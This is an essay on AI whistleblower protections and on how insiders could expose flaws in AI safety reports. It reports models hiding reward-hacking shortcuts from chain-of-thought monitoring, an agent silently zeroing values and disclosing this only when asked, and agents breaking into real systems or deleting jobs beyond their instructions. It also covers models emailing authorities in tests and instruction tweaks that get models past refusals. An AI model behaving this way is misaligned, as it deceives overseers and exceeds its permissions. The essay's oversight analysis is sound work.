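- **Korbak** said the company told him that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and the company gave him no further details.
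- **Balesni** had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning understandable, so that people can monitor it. He said the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.
- **Wang** said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by the company's IT staff had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes.

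OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not say what each of them had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni wrote that he believed they had been fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

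The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. A company can reasonably limit what its staff tell an outside evaluator, and an employee can break those limits while trying to make a safety investigation more complete. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts suggest that they lost their jobs at least partly because of their contact with outsiders. Wang's suggests a different reason for hers. But all three are former employees' own accounts, and OpenAI hasn't published the evidence needed to check them.

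*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, stresses the timing. OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on September 29 that commits AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The article argues that a voluntary system lets a company share what it likes and hide the rest. The timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to hide anything, since its investigation probably began before the signing. But it does expose a practical problem with relying on evaluators, because they learn much of what they know from employees, who need to be sure of what they can safely say.

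SB 53 gives them little assurance. Even if Korbak had told METR about a catastrophic danger, the law wouldn't have protected that disclosure, because METR isn't a government agency or part of OpenAI. If any of the three had earlier reported a danger or a violation of law to a supervisor, they could argue that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them for mishandling information anyway. As of early December, no court or agency appeared to have ruled on the dismissals.

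The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's communication about their departure had made staff feel less free to disagree about safety. The NRC tested a similar claim at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant by interviewing about 75 people in one department. No American agency regularly conducts such interviews at AI companies, so outsiders can't tell whether most of OpenAI's safety staff share the researchers' view.

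### Who heard what

| Disclosure | Who heard it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | The press | Specific: contract terms |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | The public | General danger and company secrecy |
| Complaint about OpenAI, July 2024 | The SEC | Specific: contract terms |
| Kokotajlo's interview, August 2024 | The press | Pressure on research, without a named example |
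| Saunders's testimony, September 2024 | Congress | Specific: contract terms and weak access controls |
| Coxon's post, September 2026 | The public, then Congress | General danger |
| Korbak's and Balesni's contacts, 2026 | METR and other outside safety groups | Apparently specific: an incident, and the monitoring of models |

Only the complaint to the SEC is known to have gone to a regulator, and it was about contracts. None of these people is known to have told an agency that a particular safety test or document was wrong.

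Others may have done so quietly. A researcher who sent the Attorney General a report about a misleading test result would have good reason not to mention it on X, and the report would be exempt from public records requests. Coxon's post and the Right to Warn letter are known because they were published, so the table probably overstates how often AI insiders give general warnings instead of specific evidence. The Attorney General's first summary, due in January 2027, could give the public its first idea of how many such cases exist if it includes the number and subjects of the reports.

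## Which flaws in AI safety research an insider could reveal

AI developers now publish hundreds of pages of test results, so an insider who wanted to report a misleading safety document to an agency would have plenty of material. Most of the ways those results could mislead would be known to someone inside the company.

### What developers publish and who checks it

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A system card describes the tests done on a particular model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) covered misuse and cheating on tasks, and for the first time included a detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. In a risk report, a developer estimates the danger from all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk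 Report* (August 2026) includes models the company uses only internally.

Outsiders check some of this, mostly at the companies' invitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. The four companies let it use their best internal models and see non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have.

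Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself discloses the ties. The point about access is the strongest, since a nuclear plant's owner can't remove the NRC's resident inspectors after a critical report.

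Governments do some testing too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and found that the model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that count. The institute didn't need a whistleblower to learn this, because its own staff ran the test and had the records.

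### Who would know about each flaw

| Flaw | Who would know | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting of test runs | Whoever ran the tests | Logs of every run |
| A different model or setup tested from the one in use | Engineers who release the model | Fingerprints of the model files; settings |
| Training that spoiled a test | Engineers who build the training tasks | Records of what the training system graded |
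| Staff objections left out | The objectors and the document's authors | Drafts, comments and messages |
| An error nobody noticed | Nobody | An audit |

Selective reporting is easier with AI models than with drugs, because a team can repeat a test in hours. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs. A batch of 20 runs has a 36 percent chance of showing no misbehavior at all. A team that runs five batches has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish:

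1 − (1 − 0.95²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.89

Every number in the published batch would be real. A reader could not detect the other four batches, but the person who ran them would know about them, and so would anyone with the computing logs.

A mismatch between the tested model and the one in use can be just as hard to see, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The safeguards around the model can also differ. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't cover some contractors' conversations for eleven months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that about 50,000 people took part in those conversations, which carried a label marking them as internal use. This looks like an oversight,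 and Anthropic disclosed it, but an engineer who had known about the label could have told an official which setting to check.

Training can invalidate a test if the training material is too similar to the test, or if training changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure. The published score may then be accurate but no longer measure what readers think it does.

Omitting staff objections is the easiest flaw for a company to prevent. When Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025, it also released a critical review by its own staff, even though those who wrote the report didn't agree with all of it, according to Anthropic's announcement of the pilot. Anthropic also let its technical staff read the passages it had removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025), so many more people could notice if a passage had been cut to avoid embarrassment.

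A whistleblower can't report an error that nobody has noticed. Anthropic meant to keep transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behavior out of its training data, but according to the passages thezvi quotes, the filters were misconfigured for "several model generations without anyone noticing." The company now suspects that all its production models with knowledge from after December 2024 learned from some of the transcripts.

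Only checking finds errors like these, and it can be cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 8 percent of training episodes for its Mythos Preview model had exposed the model's private reasoning to the system that graded it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that someone who knew what to look for would probably have found the error by reading 100 random samples. The arithmetic supports this:

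1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98 percent

An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and the same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal errors. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, and that those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

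An engineer may see an odd setting without realizing that a published safety claim depends on it, much as NRC inspectors watched Millstone unload its fuel without comparing the practice to the safety analysis. Giving more staff the published documents and asking them to look for mismatches would help them notice some of these errors, which they could then report.

### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

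AI models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A model that plans to pass a programming test by tampering with it will often mention the plan in its reasoning. If training penalizes the model for writing about such plans, the model can avoid the penalty by not tampering or by tampering without mentioning it.

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's reasoning in one training run. According to Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during the run. But signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

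Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the signs of cheating are a fair measure of their number. The totals would then be

Start: 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned

End: 126 shortcuts, 46 of them unmentioned

Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80, much less than 61 percent, perhaps because the model used fewer words about each one. In a comparable run without the error, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

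If Google had missed the error or kept quiet about it, a reader could have seen a chart in which cheating in the model's reasoning fell by more than half, with no sign in the chart that anything was wrong. Finding the error required the solutions and a record of the text the grading system had received, and Google held both. The engineers with access to that run and whoever analyzed it afterward could have reported the problem.

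The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so leaving it out wouldn't have made Google's claims about Gemini 4 Argon false. The same error matters more when it affects a model that people use. Anthropic estimated in August, in figures quoted by thezvi, that it trained on exposed reasoning in 5.1 percent of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on the reasoning in its case for safety, which limits the damage. A developer that did rely on it would have lost much of its evidence.

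Current law might not protect a Google employee in California who reported the error. The danger provision of SB 53 would apply as poorly here as it did to the researcher with the software error. If Google had cited the cleaner reasoning as proof that a released model was under control, and managers knew why it was cleaner, an employee could reasonably suspect that the statement was illegally misleading and would be protected when reporting it to the state. If Google had published nothing about the reasoning, the employee would have no such statement to report.

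### What METR saw in the unpublished text

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards.

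They had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published version could find no mistake in its argument and still be too confident in the monitoring.

The review was otherwise quite limited. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. A reviewer who reads the internal version won't be misled by redactions but can still be misled by the report itself. If an engineer's worst example never reached the people writing the report, METR wouldn't have seen it either, and only the engineer could have pointed out the omission.

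METR got much more data for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was at least free to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing. A regulator could ask for the same right for every outside reviewer, since officials could use these descriptions to decide which records to request.

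### Disagreement and falsification

At Cetero, the records listed chemists who weren't in the building. AI safety research offers insiders fewer facts like that to report, because experts still disagree about what many of the tests mean. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A good score on a safety test may also mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that test.

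This leaves an insider with two kinds of complaint. A researcher who thinks the July models crossed Anthropic's threshold would be reporting an opinion that METR considers plausible and Anthropic rejects. An official could investigate that complaint for a year and still have only another opinion. But if a researcher knows that a manager left out four of five batches of test runs, an official with the right logs could confirm that fact in an afternoon. An AI whistleblower program would work best if it focused at first on the second kind of complaint.

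Even a clear fact shows a violation only if there is a rule to compare it with. A drug company writes a trial's protocol before it sees the results, so an inspector can compare the two. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Anthropic revised two of its risk thresholds before the August report, and thezvi expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some changes are sensible, because the science is young. A regulator could still require each developer to file its test plan before testing starts, including the number of runs and the model's fingerprint. If a developer then quietly dropped four batches, an inspector could show that it departed from the plan without having to settle the science.

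The official reading the complaint must also understand it. Britain's AI Security Institute has staff who can run a frontier model through a hacking exercise and interpret the results, but California's offices don't yet. Ziosi explains that SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for future laws, so a false safety claim that officials can't detect could mislead legislators as well as the public.

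Small teams make reporting riskier. If only four people know about the missing batches and the state asks for the logs of that test, the manager has four suspects, one of whom probably raised the problem in a meeting. A whistleblower in a drug trial with hundreds of sites is much harder to identify. The state could make AI whistleblowers harder to identify too by asking every large developer each quarter for the complete logs of several randomly chosen tests. A request prompted by a tip would then look like any other. Routine inspections protect nuclear workers in the same way.

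AI companies also have good reasons for secrecy. Test results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and details of training methods could help a competitor. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." But drug companies and reactor owners routinely give their trade secrets to regulators. Companies can also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

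### Awards without fines to share

An award that is a percentage of fines would be small under the AI laws, and for a flaw that broke no law it would be nothing. A government could offer a fixed payment instead. Suppose a researcher faces the same expected loss of $1 million as the accountant in the earlier example, and a report has a 25 percent chance of earning the award. To cover the loss, the award would have to be

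$1 million ÷ 0.25 = $4 million

If ten large developers each paid an annual fee of $1 million, the fund could afford two such awards a year. The fee would be at most 0.2 percent of each company's revenue.

The best argument for paying whistleblowers is that the people who know the most have a great deal to lose, including equity. Catching a bad safety test is also just as valuable when it doesn't lead to a fine. The best time to correct a test concerning biological weapons is before anyone has been harmed and there are any damages to recover.

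One argument against paying whistleblowers is that an agency must decide someone was right before giving them $4 million, and for many safety questions it couldn't, because the science is disputed. Researchers might also present ordinary disagreements as misconduct to win an award. Someone who builds tests could even be tempted to plant an error, wait for the company to publish the result and then report it. This would be rare, but it is easier to plant an error in code than in a reactor. Finally, some AI researchers have spoken out at great personal sacrifice without any award, which suggests that they don't need a financial incentive. Paying them could even weaken their motivation, as it did for some people in the survey experiments.

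An agency could reconcile the two sides by limiting awards to flaws that a company record can confirm, such as a hidden test run or a false model fingerprint, and refusing them to anyone who caused the flaw. For everyone else, it could cover legal costs and replace pay and equity lost by reporting. That would help a researcher who raised a reasonable doubt and turned out to be wrong, without giving anyone a reason to invent a doubt. I expect this support to do more than awards at first, because a researcher can count on it without predicting whether an agency will agree.

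### When AI systems do the research

An insider can reveal a flaw only if a person saw it, which is becoming less certain as AI systems take over more of the work. Google reported in October that parts of its AI research were becoming automated, although humans remained involved. According to thezvi, an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

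A problem is less likely to be reported when fewer people work on a project. In the earlier example, there was a 20 percent chance that at least one of five people who knew of a flaw would report it. If each person's chance of reporting stays the same, the chance of a report falls to 9 percent with two people and about 4 percent with one. The last person left on a project is also the easiest to identify, so the real chance probably falls faster than this.

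AI systems can also introduce flaws. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave AI agents research tasks that the agents might object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took a set of numbers meant to change another model's behavior and replaced them with zeros, which had no effect. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the replacement only when the researchers asked it directly. Several other models also made changes without permission but reported them. Because the researchers had set up the situation, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. But a milder case has occurred in real work at Anthropic. The company asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, and Claude only improved existing kinds. According to thezvi, staff discovered this three days later by reading the notebook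 by hand.

Automation gives investigators a large advantage because AI agents can leave a complete written record, which the chemists at Cetero didn't do, but reading it all is difficult. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and its first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts, so Anthropic used Claude instead. Some work may also go unrecorded or unread. Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers, and in one case it noticed a group of unmonitored agents only because one of them had deleted other people's jobs.

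### AI models as reporters

If AI systems see more of the work than people do, they might also report its flaws. In tests described in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed journalists and law enforcement when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. The testers had given it the tools to do so and told it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such reporting could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

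*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test that counts how often models contact the authorities or the press after seeing evidence of great harm. A test in which the harm is always present can measure how often a model stays silent, but not how often it would accuse an innocent person.

False accusations could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks for companies and 100 of those involve serious wrongdoing. The agents report 90 of the 100, but they also report one in every 1,000 of the innocent tasks:

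90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 percent

Even though the agents would wrongly report just 0.1 percent of innocent tasks, only one report in 12 would be true. The NRC substantiates reactor concerns at more than twice that rate. An agent may also see a few files without the email that explains them, and someone who wanted to harm a competitor could plant false documents for the agent to find.

The company that runs an agent also has a lot of control over it. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* is mainly about agents that people use to watch others. It found that models often refused such tasks, but simple changes to the instructions got even the most advanced models to cooperate. A company could probably use similar changes to stop an agent from reporting misconduct. Retaliation laws wouldn't apply, since the agent isn't an employee.

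Questioning AI models may be a better use of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid the zeros until someone asked. A regulator could require developers to ask each research agent, at the end of an experiment, whether it had changed anything without permission or left out any results, and to keep the answers. A model that lied would pass, so the answers couldn't replace an inspection of the logs. But the questions would take almost no effort to ask, and a false answer on file would give an investigator something specific to check.

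Anthropic already publishes something similar in its August risk report, which includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. The review raised some of the same doubts as outside critics. From it, thezvi noticed that Anthropic had removed an entire item from the public version of the part about how well its monitoring works. Although the review helped outsiders see where to look, it is no substitute for an independent one, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and decided whether to print its comments.
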